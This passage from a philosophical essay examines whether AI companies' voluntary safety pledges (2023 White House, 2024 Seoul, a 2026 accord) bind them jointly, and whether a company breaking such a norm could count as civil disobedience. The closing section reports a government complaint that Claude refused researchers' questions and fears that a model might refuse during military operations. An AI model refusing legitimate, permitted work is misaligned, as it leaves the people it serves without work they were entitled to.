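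A person can reverse her own decision by changing her mind, but a joint commitment stays in force until all the parties agree to cancel it. A party who acts against it before then withholds something he owes the others. Each of them then has the standing to rebuke him and demand that he do his part, which a bystander who merely disapproves does not have. Gilbert allows for exceptions. If two people walking together understood from the start that either could leave at any time, leaving wrongs nobody. She also thinks people can owe it to each other to keep an agreement with a bad purpose, although other considerations may outweigh that obligation.

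Gilbert argued in a 1993 paper, *Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?*, that an agreement is more than a set of promises. Suppose two developers promise each other that they will hire outside auditors. If both promises are unconditional and the first developer breaks its promise, the second must still hire auditors, which is not how people usually understand an agreement. If each promises to hire auditors only once the other has done so, both can wait forever. A joint commitment avoids both problems, because it binds the two developers from the same moment and neither has to act first.

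### Shared intentions and parallel pledges

Michael Bratman requires much less for people to act together. In *Shared Agency* (2014), he describes two people who intend to paint a house. Each intends that they paint it together, partly because the other intends it too, and through plans that fit together. Their plans do not fit if one is determined to paint the whole house red and the other blue. All of this is common knowledge between them.

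A shared intention consists of what each person intends, so it lapses when one of them changes her mind. She may still have wronged her partner if, say, they planned to paint a house together and he has already bought the paint. Bratman explains such wrongs with principles like Scanlon's, under which she may owe him only a timely warning.

People can also make the same pledge at the same time without acting together. Twenty shopkeepers might each put up a notice on the same morning promising customers to close on Sundays. If one later opens on a Sunday, the others may resent the lost trade, but he made his promise to the customers, not to them.

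A signing ceremony could produce a joint commitment, a shared intention, or a set of parallel pledges. A developer that has made a joint commitment needs the others' consent before it stops, so announcing its departure is not enough. A developer that only shared an intention owes the others a warning if they were relying on it. A developer that made a parallel pledge must answer to whoever received the pledge, which may not include its rivals.

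### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration collected voluntary commitments from AI companies in two rounds, in July and September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that the President and Vice President "received" these commitments from 15 companies, and that Apple had since signed too. On this description, each company made its commitment to the government, and it is incidental that its rivals did the same.

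The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, supports that reading. It lists things a company can do regardless of what others do, such as protecting model weights or publishing a report on each significant new model. The two rounds also differed in scope. The July text, which Google and OpenAI accepted, covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier, while the September text covered models more powerful than the best one the company itself had made. A company far behind the leaders would therefore have to report on its next flagship model if it had signed in September, but not if it had signed in July. Companies that meant to bind themselves jointly would have had reason to agree on one rule.

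One of the eight commitments calls for the companies to cooperate by establishing or joining "a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards. But the text cites the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as an example, and a company can adopt that framework on its own.

The text contains no procedure for leaving. The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. It would be a strained reading to conclude that a company may leave early because an intention is weaker than a promise. The companies use "commit" for the individual undertakings, and the sentence about regulation sets how long those undertakings will last, which would be pointless if every signatory could stop whenever it liked.

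The government has the clearest right to complain of a breach because it received the commitments. For the same reason, it could release the companies from them. If the companies made the commitments to the office of the president rather than to Joe Biden personally, the power to release them passed to Donald Trump in January 2025. Rivals have a weaker case because a rival would have to show that it had relied on the others' pledges. Members of the public would have to appeal to something like Scanlon's principle of due care.

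### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable", according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

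This is the closest that developers have come to a collective pause pledge, but each company sets its own thresholds. If the companies had committed as a body, one would expect them to have promised to keep the total risk from all their models below some level, but none did. Four companies also joined after the summit. Companies can join a joint commitment later if its founders have made it clear that newcomers are welcome, but they can make parallel pledges without asking the founders.

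On the other hand, the signatories publicly accepted identical words at a summit of governments, and each knew who else was signing. That satisfies Gilbert's requirement of openness. It satisfies the rest of her account only if they were expressing readiness to be bound jointly, rather than to take on the same obligation separately, and the wording does not settle this. The undertaking not to develop or deploy is most naturally read as a promise that each company made to the same audience of governments, the public and the other companies.

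The signatories made no provision for withdrawing, but they noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. A company can fairly use this caveat to replace a poor test, or to move a threshold that it set before it understood the danger. It is a bad excuse for abandoning the commitment itself, since changing an approach assumes that the aim stays the same.

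Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, keeps two pledges to delay a model, and both depend on its competitors. The Seoul undertaking has no such condition. If Anthropic could not bring a model's risks below its thresholds while a rival was just as far along and no safer, its own policy might let it continue, but the Seoul undertaking would not. Anthropic could answer that it defines the thresholds itself, and that it may count as intolerable only the risk it adds to what rivals have already created. This would reconcile the two documents, but it would also add a condition to the Seoul text that few readers in 2024 could have guessed was there.

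Governments are best placed to complain, because the companies agreed to give them more detailed information than they publish. The public can complain about secrecy, but a signatory may withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit", and in practice the signatory is the first to judge whether it would.

### The White House Accord of 2026

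The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is Gilbert's term, though presumably not a reference to her theory. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

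- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

Despite the subtitle, each company carries out all four separately. The signatories declare that every company is responsible for "its own technology", and close with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They need to act together only to meet regularly and establish standards, a commitment that Mascellino (2026) also reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord is therefore best read as six parallel pledges plus a joint commitment to set standards. A signatory that stopped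 attending the meetings would wrong the other five in Gilbert's sense, but it is less clear that a signatory would wrong them by dismissing its auditor.

The companies may have a legal reason to keep the joint part of their commitments small. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement looks more like a cartel the more firmly it binds rivals to hold back, so lawyers are likely to prefer wording that lets each company decide for itself.

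Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But all four layers are tasks for companies, so he is closer to a recipient of the pledges than to a fellow party, and could complain if a company broke one. Although customers and the public took no part in the agreement, they can point to the signatories' statement that these steps will give them confidence in the technology, which makes them intended beneficiaries.

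The Accord has no exit procedure and no end date. In 2023 the companies tied their commitments to the arrival of regulation, but in 2026 they said they were committed to the controls whether or not a law required them. That statement makes it harder for a signatory to argue later that events have made its pledge obsolete.

It was also hard at first to say what would count as breaking the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. In November, Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the Accord does not define who may serve as an auditor or what independence requires. One signatory could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, while another could pay for a thorough inspection by a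 firm with no connection to it. Both would claim to have complied, and neither could easily criticize the other.

The government and the signatories have since filled in some of these details. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) covers a meeting on 3 December between officials and the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. According to the White House, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. A signatory that enters January without an external auditor will therefore have missed a deadline it accepted, while one whose board committee doesn't meet until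 February may only have fallen short of an aim.

The dates give rivals, officials and the public something definite to complain about. They also make the government more central, since it called the meeting and announced the results. But the government has not yet answered Desai's question about who counts as independent.

### The duty of fair play

A company that owes its rivals nothing under any of these texts might still treat them unfairly. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed the idea in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964) for just schemes that benefit their members, require some sacrifice from each, and work only if nearly everyone cooperates. A member can often stop contributing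 and still enjoy the results, because the others carry on. Rawls held that someone who has accepted the benefits must not take advantage of this.

For example, a village might limit fishing so that its lake does not run out of fish. A villager who breaks the limit by fishing at night catches more than his neighbours only because they hold back, and this is unfair to them even if he never promised to keep to the limit.

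Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot create obligations for others by handing them benefits. He imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day playing music and telling stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the broadcasts. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick denied that you must give up a day for a scheme you never asked for.

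A. John Simmons answered part of this objection in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) by distinguishing accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. The listener in Nozick's story cannot help hearing the broadcasts. Someone accepts a benefit if they try to get it, or if they take it willingly, knowing that it comes from other people's cooperation.

Companies that sign safety commitments usually pass this test. Nobody forced the benefits on them, and they travelled to Seoul or Washington to sign a public document. Reputation is the benefit people mention most often. In its headline, for example, ITPro credited four companies with a promise to halt development before any of them had halted anything. But this benefit does not quite fit the theory, because fair play concerns what a company gains from the restraint of others, and much of a company's good reputation comes from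 its own signature.

Lighter regulation is a better example of a benefit that developers produce together. A government is unlikely to hold off on regulating because one developer promises to behave, but it may if most of the leading developers make that promise. Crowell & Moring's briefing describes how the White House endorsed corporate "self-policing" while calls for regulation were growing. If the Accord helped to keep regulation light, the signatories produced that benefit together. Each also depends on the others to keep it, because a conspicuous failure by one could lead to laws for all.

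But lighter regulation also casts doubt on whether the scheme is just, as Rawls requires. If the companies' pledges mainly kept legislators away while the public bore the same risks, the signatories would owe each other no more fair play than members of a price-fixing ring do. The duty of fair play is only as strong as the protection their restraint gives other people. On Gilbert's theory, however, even members of the ring would have standing to rebuke one another.

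### A signatory that leaves alone

Suppose one of the six companies announces in spring 2027 that it no longer accepts the Accord and will stop using an external auditor. It gives its reasons and the date the change takes effect, and the other five continue to follow the Accord.

If the Accord is a joint commitment throughout, the company remains bound despite its announcement until the other five signatories agree to release it. Until then, they may demand that it reinstate the auditor. "Voluntary" normally describes how a party came to be bound, so the company cannot establish a right to leave just by pointing out that the commitment was voluntary. People who marry voluntarily, for example, cannot end the marriage by announcing that it is over. The company would need evidence that the signatories understood from the start that each could leave at will.

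On Bratman's account, the shared intention ends when the company makes its announcement, and the company owes the others whatever its earlier assurances led them to rely on. If a rival had delayed a product because it believed all six would wait for their auditors, the company should at least have warned that rival in time. If the auditor clause is a parallel pledge, which is the better reading, the company must answer mainly to the government and the public.

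Fair play adds an obligation that holds however the commitment is read. A company that leaves has already enjoyed lighter regulation that the others helped to secure, and although it cannot return that benefit, it can stop relying on it. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the Accord's principles. If a company left the Accord and then lobbied against the bill on the grounds that the industry polices itself, it would be taking advantage of the restraint of the five that stayed, even if it had been completely open about leaving.

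### A signatory that stops after most of the others

Suppose that four of the six companies have already dismissed their auditors, a fifth wants to do the same, and the sixth still complies. If the commitment is joint, then on Gilbert's theory the four broke it but did not cancel it, because cancelling requires everyone's agreement. That agreement can be tacit, so the six would probably have ended the commitment if they had all let the practice lapse without complaint. As long as the sixth company objects, the fifth should seek its consent. The four that stopped first are formally entitled to rebuke the fifth, but they would look ridiculous because they did the same thing themselves.

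Bratman's theory supports the opposite conclusion. Each party intended to act partly because the others intended to, and most no longer intend to, so little of the shared intention remains.

Rawls's version of fair play also lets the fifth company leave, because his duty applies to schemes in which nearly everyone cooperates. Hart's version leaves the company with a small obligation, because it gives a right to restraint from others to those who have restrained themselves, which now means the sixth company. The fifth does not owe the sixth a permanent audit after the scheme has collapsed, but it could fairly be asked to give notice and try to rescue the arrangement before leaving.

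However, the number of signatories that have abandoned a commitment can be a misleading guide to whether another may do so. Some safeguards, such as an agreement to slow down, are worth having only if nearly everyone adopts them. An external audit can help even if only one company has it, because an auditor who finds that the company's model can break into other firms' computers protects those firms. If the other signatories stop commissioning audits, the remaining company owes them less, but its customers and the people its models could harm have as much reason as before to object if it stops too.

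### A developer that never signed

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting at which the six companies signed the Accord, but the Hindustan Times reports that neither of them signed it. Both companies have obligations under the Seoul commitments, which they had accepted, but none under the Accord. Gilbert requires each party to express readiness to be bound, and attending without signing does not do that, whatever the reason for not signing. The signatories' statement that "every company" is responsible for its own technology does not bind the other companies, because the signatories had no authority to speak for them.

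Only the principle of fair play could bind a developer that has signed nothing. Such a developer also gains from lighter regulation and from any public trust that the signatories earn. But it receives these benefits whether it wants them or not, much as Nozick's listener hears the music, and on Simmons's account merely receiving benefits creates no obligation. This changes if the developer knowingly takes advantage of the others' restraint, for example by telling legislators that the Accord has made a law unnecessary, or by rushing out a model to win customers while its rivals wait for their auditors.

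In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), George Klosko argues that people may owe a contribution to a scheme even if they never sought its benefits, as long as it fairly supplies something indispensable, such as national defence, and the benefit is worth the contribution. Protection against catastrophic misuse of AI could qualify, but someone would have to show that the Accord provides it, which is difficult while a company can choose its own auditor and test. The burden must also be fair. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford expensive assessments, and a small developer that had no part in writing the rules could reasonably refuse costs set for a company the size of Google.

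Even where the duty applies, a developer can meet it by showing similar restraint without signing the Accord. Paying for equally demanding audits and publishing the results would be enough.

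## Civil disobedience and whether a company can practise it

A developer might admit that it had an obligation to others to follow a safety rule and still claim that it was right to break the rule openly in protest. Citizens have long defended breaking the law in this way, and theories of civil disobedience set out when someone may defy a rule without rejecting the wider system of rules. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for people with little power who face a state, whereas a leading AI company has a great deal of power and is not defying a state when it breaks a voluntary rule.

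### Rawls's definition and conditions

In 1846 Henry David Thoreau went to jail in Concord, Massachusetts, for refusing to pay his poll tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that Thoreau usually gets credit for the term, which, four years after his death, became the title of his essay about the refusal.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience, as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or government policy. The person who commits it appeals to the majority on principles of justice that she thinks they share. She acts openly, gives the authorities fair notice and accepts the legal consequences, to show that she respects the legal system even while she breaks one of its laws.

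Rawls held that civil disobedience in a nearly just society is justified only if it opposes a substantial and clear injustice. He chiefly meant violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, and blatant denials of equal opportunity. He was more reluctant to include unfair economic policies, because judging them takes a lot of information and people can disagree about them in good faith.

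Dissenters must also have tried ordinary appeals to the majority and failed. They need not have tried every legal route, but they should have reason to think that trying again would be useless. Finally, they have to consider other groups with complaints as strong as their own. If all these groups broke the law at once, respect for the law could collapse and everyone would be worse off. Rawls thought the groups should coordinate so that each can protest while the total lawbreaking stays within what the system can bear.

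Rawls distinguished civil disobedience from conscientious refusal, in which someone declines to obey an order or a legal requirement for reasons of conscience. A pacifist who will not fight is the usual example. Someone who refuses on these grounds need not appeal to principles that the majority shares, and may have no hope of changing the law. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse to salute the flag, for instance, want to be exempt from the salute, not to abolish it.

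A developer that breaks a safety rule is rarely in the same position as a pacifist. A pacifist asks to be excused from something, whereas the developer usually wants to do something the rule would delay, such as training or releasing a model. To defend that as a form of dissent, it must meet the more demanding conditions for civil disobedience.

### Dworkin's three kinds of disobedience

Ronald Dworkin's essay "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest", in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), classifies civil disobedience by the dissenter's reasons.

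Integrity-based disobedience is refusing to do what the law requires because one's conscience forbids it. Before the American Civil War, for example, the law required people in the northern states to help return escaped slaves to their owners. A northerner who thought this wicked could not in good conscience comply while campaigning for repeal, because handing over even one person would be wrong.

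Justice-based disobedience aims to stop the majority from oppressing a minority, as civil rights demonstrators did when they sat at lunch counters reserved for white people. In policy-based disobedience, the dissenters think a policy is foolish or dangerous for everybody, including the majority who support it. Dworkin's example was the 1980s protests against American nuclear missiles in Europe.

He also distinguished persuasive from non-persuasive strategies of disobedience. Protesters use a persuasive strategy if they block the road to a missile base for an afternoon in the hope that people will see them on the news, listen to their arguments and change their minds. If they keep the road blocked until the base can no longer operate, they are using a non-persuasive strategy, which makes the policy harder to pursue until the majority gives it up while still believing in it.

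Dworkin thought that dissenters could sometimes use non-persuasive means against injustice, because a majority has no right to treat a minority unjustly. People who merely think a policy unwise cannot use this defence. They accept that the majority is entitled to decide what serves the common interest, and complain only that it has decided badly. If they make the policy too burdensome to continue, they replace the majority's judgment with their own. Dworkin found policy-based disobedience by non-persuasive means the hardest kind to defend.

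A developer that thinks a safety norm is unwise has a policy-based objection. For example, OpenAI relied on a judgment about which safeguards work when it stopped testing its models for large-scale persuasion before release. It was revising its own framework and did not present the change as a protest, but its disagreement with the old rule was policy-based, because the testing had done nobody an injustice.

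Such a developer can try to persuade others by publishing evidence that a test fails to measure the danger and running a better test alongside it. Or it can release its model without the test and win customers from rivals still waiting for their results. Those rivals may then drop the test too, to avoid losing more customers, even if they still think it valuable. One can tell these strategies apart by asking whether the departure would achieve its aim if it persuaded nobody. A commercial release usually would, since the developer still gets its product to market.

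Dworkin's objection loses some force here because it depends on the authority of a democratic majority, and no electorate voted for most voluntary safety norms. But a company that departs from a rule it wrote with five other companies may still be forcing a decision on them and on the people the rule protects.

Developers can also object on grounds of justice or integrity. A small company that could not afford audits designed for its largest rivals would have a complaint about justice. On grounds of integrity, a company might refuse to tell a government how its model could help someone make a pathogen, because it expects the government to misuse the details. Both companies could more justifiably appeal to conscience than one that merely expects a rule to do more harm than good.

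### Wider definitions and the right to disobey

Later philosophers have found Rawls's definition too narrow. Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that disobedience can begin covertly and still be civil if the person later takes responsibility for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view covers Edward Snowden, who secretly copied classified documents about American surveillance and then identified himself and gave his reasons. By the same reasoning, a developer that quietly broke a safety norm might still qualify as a dissenter if it soon admitted and defended what it had done.

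Robin Celikates goes further and counts confrontational and disruptive protest as civil. He also points out that people often disobey the law in their own interest, as when residents try to stop a motorway near their homes. A developer's profit therefore does not by itself show that its protest is a sham. But Celikates sees disobedience as a way for ordinary citizens to challenge institutions that have stopped responding to them. That description hardly fits the companies whose leaders signed the White House Accord beside the president, since they can easily get a response from the government.

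Philosophers disagree about whether civil disobedience can target private bodies. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* contrasts Brownlee with Joseph Raz, who in *The Authority of Law* (1979) excluded protests against the decisions of banks, trade unions and private universities. Brownlee includes them if the protest also challenges the legal system that lets those bodies decide. A norm that developers wrote for themselves is more like a trade union's rule than a statute, so breaking it cannot be civil disobedience on Raz's view. It might be on Brownlee's if a law were broken and the real target was government policy, such as a decision to leave safety to the industry.

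Raz also doubted that people in a liberal state have a moral right to civil disobedience, because the law there already protects their right to take part in politics, and a further right to break the law would protect bad causes as well as good ones. He accepted that a particular act of disobedience could be justified, but only if its cause was good. A developer therefore cannot defend a deviation by claiming a right to dissent. Although it is legally free to depart from a voluntary norm, it still has to show that its reasons are good.

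### The debate about companies

In *Corporate Disobedience* (2018), the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman surveys the many reasons companies break laws. Brewers and liquor dealers openly defied prohibition in the nineteenth century. A cereal manufacturer printed health claims about fibre on its boxes in defiance of regulations, and technology companies refused government orders for assistance to protect their users' privacy. Marijuana businesses have earned billions of dollars from sales that federal law prohibited.

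Pollman considers some corporate lawbreaking repugnant and without social value, but thinks some of it has helped improve the law. She lists features that bear on how to judge it, though she offers no general verdict. They include whether the company acted openly, whether it was seeking to change the law or only reacting to enforcement, and whether it was run for profit. She also explains why corporate law is a weak check on disobedience. American companies may be formed only for lawful purposes, but the right to enforce that limit belongs to shareholders, who may gain from the breach.

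Susanna Ripken (2024) argues in *Corporate Civil Disobedience* that if the purpose of civil disobedience is to draw attention to injustice, start a public debate and bring about reform, a corporation can arguably serve that purpose as well as an individual can. She acknowledges the costs and risks of defying the law, but regards corporate civil disobedience as a potentially useful part of a well-functioning democracy. Her case is most convincing when a company resists something its users cannot resist themselves. If a government secretly orders a telephone company to hand over everyone's messages, for example, the customers cannot protest because they do not know about the order.

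Whether a company can practise civil disobedience depends largely on how broadly the term is defined. *Civil Disobedience in a Business Context* (Ostas, 2010) uses it for any conscientious noncompliance with law, a usage Rawls considered customary but too broad. Far more companies can practise civil disobedience in this sense, but the definition no longer requires them to act openly.

Companies can also use the term to make ordinary resistance to regulation sound noble. Charles Murray of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, urged businesses to break laws they considered "pointless, stupid or tyrannical". The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not ‘Civil Disobedience’* answered that he had profoundly misunderstood the idea. In *By the People* (2015), Murray proposed a legal defence fund that would fight so many cases that regulators could not afford to enforce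 the rules he objected to. This strategy is non-persuasive in Dworkin's sense, because regulators would have to give way whatever they thought of the rules.

Robert Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, criticises a similar strategy among technology companies. Uber and Lyft began operating in many cities in violation of local taxi laws, built up a large following and later won legalisation in some of them. Hughes argues that a business must obey a regulation it dislikes when three things are true:

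- the business relies on other people respecting its own large or complex property rights
- well-informed people can reasonably defend the regulation in good faith
- there is a political process through which the business could try to change the regulation

Hughes argues partly from fairness. A company expects others to respect its bank accounts, leases and patents even if they think the law that protects them is unjust, so it cannot consistently ignore the legal rights of others whenever it has doubts about those rights. Hughes says these include a competitor's right to compete only with businesses that follow the same regulations. But a business that broke a segregation law would do nothing wrong, because nobody could reasonably defend racial segregation.

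He also argues that lawbreaking can deprive other people of a say. He imagines that a woman called Jane, who believes walkers should be free to cross private land, starts crossing it and encourages others to join her. Landowners cannot watch every field, so a small minority of determined walkers can make the trespass law unenforceable, even if the landowners persuade nearly everyone else that the law is good. In ordinary civil disobedience, by contrast, protesters try to persuade voters and legislators, who can still say no.

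Hughes accepts that real democracies often ignore people without money or connections, and he thinks those people may sometimes be justified in undermining an unjust law. But a company that can get a hearing from legislators should use that access, even if the political process is flawed, because if it bypasses the process, it treats reasonable opponents as if their views did not matter.

His argument about property does not apply to voluntary safety norms, since developers have no legal right to compete only with companies that follow them. The argument about having a say applies better. If one developer releases a model without running an agreed test, and this makes the test too costly for the others to keep, it has settled the matter without persuading anybody, much as Jane does.

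In *Corporate civil disobedience*, the political theorist William Scheuerman (2025) warns supporters of the practice to be careful what they wish for, because of how large firms are organised and how much power they have. Each person in a march has chosen to be there, but a few executives can commit a company to a protest using the work of thousands of employees and the money of shareholders whom they have not consulted. A large company can also advertise, lobby and threaten to invest elsewhere, so it may get its way without having the better argument. Corporate dissent can still be good, since a large company can withstand pressure that would ruin an individual, but it is unsafe to assume that a company's defiance expresses the conscience of the people in it.

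### What changes when the rule is voluntary

Many philosophers think that breaking a law needs a special justification because people have a general duty to obey the law. Developers have no such general duty to follow voluntary norms. Their reasons to comply come from their promises and joint commitments, from fair play, and from the protection the norm gives other people. A developer that never accepted the norm may therefore have less to justify than a lawbreaker does.

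A leading AI company also has less need to break a norm to make its point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell defended civil disobedience partly because newspapers gave little space to unpopular views but eagerly reported illegal acts. The head of a leading AI company can criticise a safety norm in an essay or speech and make the news the same day, while still following the norm.

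Rawls's dissenter addresses a majority that can change the law. A developer addresses other companies, several governments and the public, who have no common assembly to vote on the norm. The developer can fairly point out that the public never voted on an agreement among its rivals. But the people its model might harm have no vote on the deviation either, so the lack of a democratic procedure is a poor reason to let one company decide for them.

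A developer that departs from a voluntary commitment does not break a law, so it faces no arrest or trial. Martin Luther King Jr. called the willingness to accept an undeserved punishment "a powerful and just weapon", because it helps to convince other people that the protester is serious. A developer may lose some goodwill by departing from a commitment, but it may gain more in sales. Even a fine may not show that the offender is serious if the offender can easily afford it. Hughes reports that Uber and Lyft together paid about $4 million in fines in the Miami area as a cost of doing business.

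A protest is no less justified because the protester benefits from it. Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama, stood to gain from an end to segregation, but she wanted relief from a burden the law had unjustly placed on her. By contrast, a company that reaches the market sooner by skipping a test gains an advantage over companies that still run the test, and would have a motive to skip it even if it thought the test worthwhile.

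Who bears the danger matters most. The students who sat at segregated lunch counters risked beatings and jail themselves. If a developer releases a model without safeguards that stop it from helping someone make a weapon, most of the danger falls on strangers who had no part in the dispute and cannot opt out.

The developer is nonviolent in the literal sense that it uses no force, but Raz noted that a lawful strike by ambulance workers can do far more harm than minor vandalism. Rawls excluded violence partly because injuring people, or interfering with their liberties, obscures the protester's appeal to them. For a safety norm, the equivalent condition is that the protest must not expose other people to serious additional risk. A developer could meet this condition if it changed the format of its safety reports, but not if it released a dangerous model without safeguards, however openly it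 did so. If it replied that its rivals had already created the same danger, it would be making an argument about consequences, which would have to be justified on those grounds and not as civil disobedience.

### Conditions that a developer could still meet

Suppose several developers have agreed to let outside testers spend four weeks checking whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. One developer comes to think the test is worthless, because the questions are so easy that every recent model answers them all correctly. The developer wants to skip the test for its next model.

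The developer's case starts well because it can publish the scores and so show the flaw to people who disagree with it. Being able to show the flaw this way is the nearest equivalent to Rawls's requirement that the injustice be clear. If the developer objected instead that the whole danger from biological weapons was exaggerated, it would be relying on forecasts that well-informed people dispute, and its complaint would be closer to the disagreements over economic policy that made Rawls hesitate.

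The requirement that civil disobedience be public also applies to departures from voluntary norms, and in one respect it is stricter there. Philosophers who reject Rawls's demand for fair notice argue that the authorities could use the warning to stop the protest, as when activists announce that they will enter a military base. A developer seldom has this excuse for withholding notice, because nobody has the legal power to make it carry out a voluntary test. A departure can count as open even if the developer discloses it only afterwards. But to justify it as a protest, the developer should announce that it will skip the test, and explain why, early enough for others to respond before the release.

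Sincerity is harder to establish, because a company may give a moral reason for what it wanted to do anyway. Outsiders can check whether its earlier statements support its objection, which is more believable if the developer criticised the test a year ago, when none of its own models was due to take it, than if it discovered the flaw in the week before a launch. A developer acting on principle would also accept the same reason from a rival, rather than call the test worthless for its own model and demand that a competitor take it.

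The condition of last resort requires the developer to ask the others to replace the test, show them its evidence and give them a reasonable time to reply. The developer can usually take the test while it waits. Four weeks of pointless questions are a nuisance, but answering them does not make the developer complicit in a wrong, as complying would have made the northerner complicit in slavery. Most policy-based objections to safety norms therefore give a developer reason to complain while it complies. But if compliance would itself be dangerous, for instance because hackers have broken into the computer where the testers store their results, the developer has a reason to withhold the model at once and explain why as soon as it safely can.

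Because skipping the test carries no punishment, the developer has to accept some other loss. It could delay its release by the same four weeks and use them to run a harder test of its own. It would then gain no time over its rivals, and outsiders would have better evidence that it objected to the test rather than the wait. Paying a sum it would easily recover from early sales would be much weaker evidence of this.

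General fidelity to the scheme means that the developer still follows the rest of the agreement and serves the purpose of the rule it breaks. This resembles what philosophers call rule departure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a relative of civil disobedience. In a rule departure, an official declines to carry out a duty of her office for reasons of conscience. She may serve the aims of the office better this way than by following every instruction, and she often breaks no law. A developer that replaces an easy biology test with a harder one is more like such an official than like a protester. The comparison fails if the developer drops the test without replacing it.

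Rawls's concern about coordination also applies here. Another developer may have an equally good complaint about the cybersecurity test, and another about the reports. If each drops the part it finds useless, little of the agreement may remain, even if no one else follows their example. They would do better to propose one set of amendments together than to exempt themselves separately.

A developer that did all of this would be dissenting honestly from a safety norm. It could still be wrong about the test, and if so, its openness would not make up for the harm.

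### Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms

In February 2026, the same week it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions on the military use of its model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, he met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term.

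Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic declined to take part in two uses of its model and left the department free to look for another supplier. This was not civil disobedience, because a supplier breaks no law by turning down a contract term. It was closer to conscientious refusal, although Rawls had in mind people who disobey a legal order, whereas Hegseth was speaking for a customer. If Anthropic thought those uses wrong, it was acting on integrity in Dworkin's sense. If it only thought current models were too unreliable for them, its objection was closer to a policy-based one, but it could act on it simply by not selling.

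Anthropic's refusal also hurt it financially. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report by Adevărul, relays the company's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed that figure, and the loss did not cripple the company, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. Still, Anthropic knew when it refused that it might lose a large customer. It has since fought the penalty in court, which is compatible with most accounts of accepting the consequences. Some philosophers think a dissenter should not complain about her punishment, but others ask only that she submit to the legal process.

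The department had a serious argument. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the government pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had said its terms did not allow. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. One can also object on democratic grounds that voters can remove a government whose military decisions they dislike, but not a supplier's management. This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to require a company to sell its model for every lawful purpose.

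The argument from conscience supports Anthropic's refusal to lift its two restrictions much better than it supports dropping its pause pledge. In keeping the restrictions, Anthropic gave up revenue and asked not to take part. Dropping the pledge left open the possibility that it would build and sell a model without the safeguards it had once thought necessary, and people harmed by such a model could not have protected themselves by choosing another supplier. Anthropic therefore has to defend that change, as it mostly did, by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe.

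A company may still be wrong to keep a restriction or right to drop one. If the department was right about active operations, Anthropic's refusal also put other people in danger. And if a rival accepts the terms that Anthropic refused, the prohibited uses may go ahead anyway, in which case Anthropic will have avoided taking part in them without protecting anyone.

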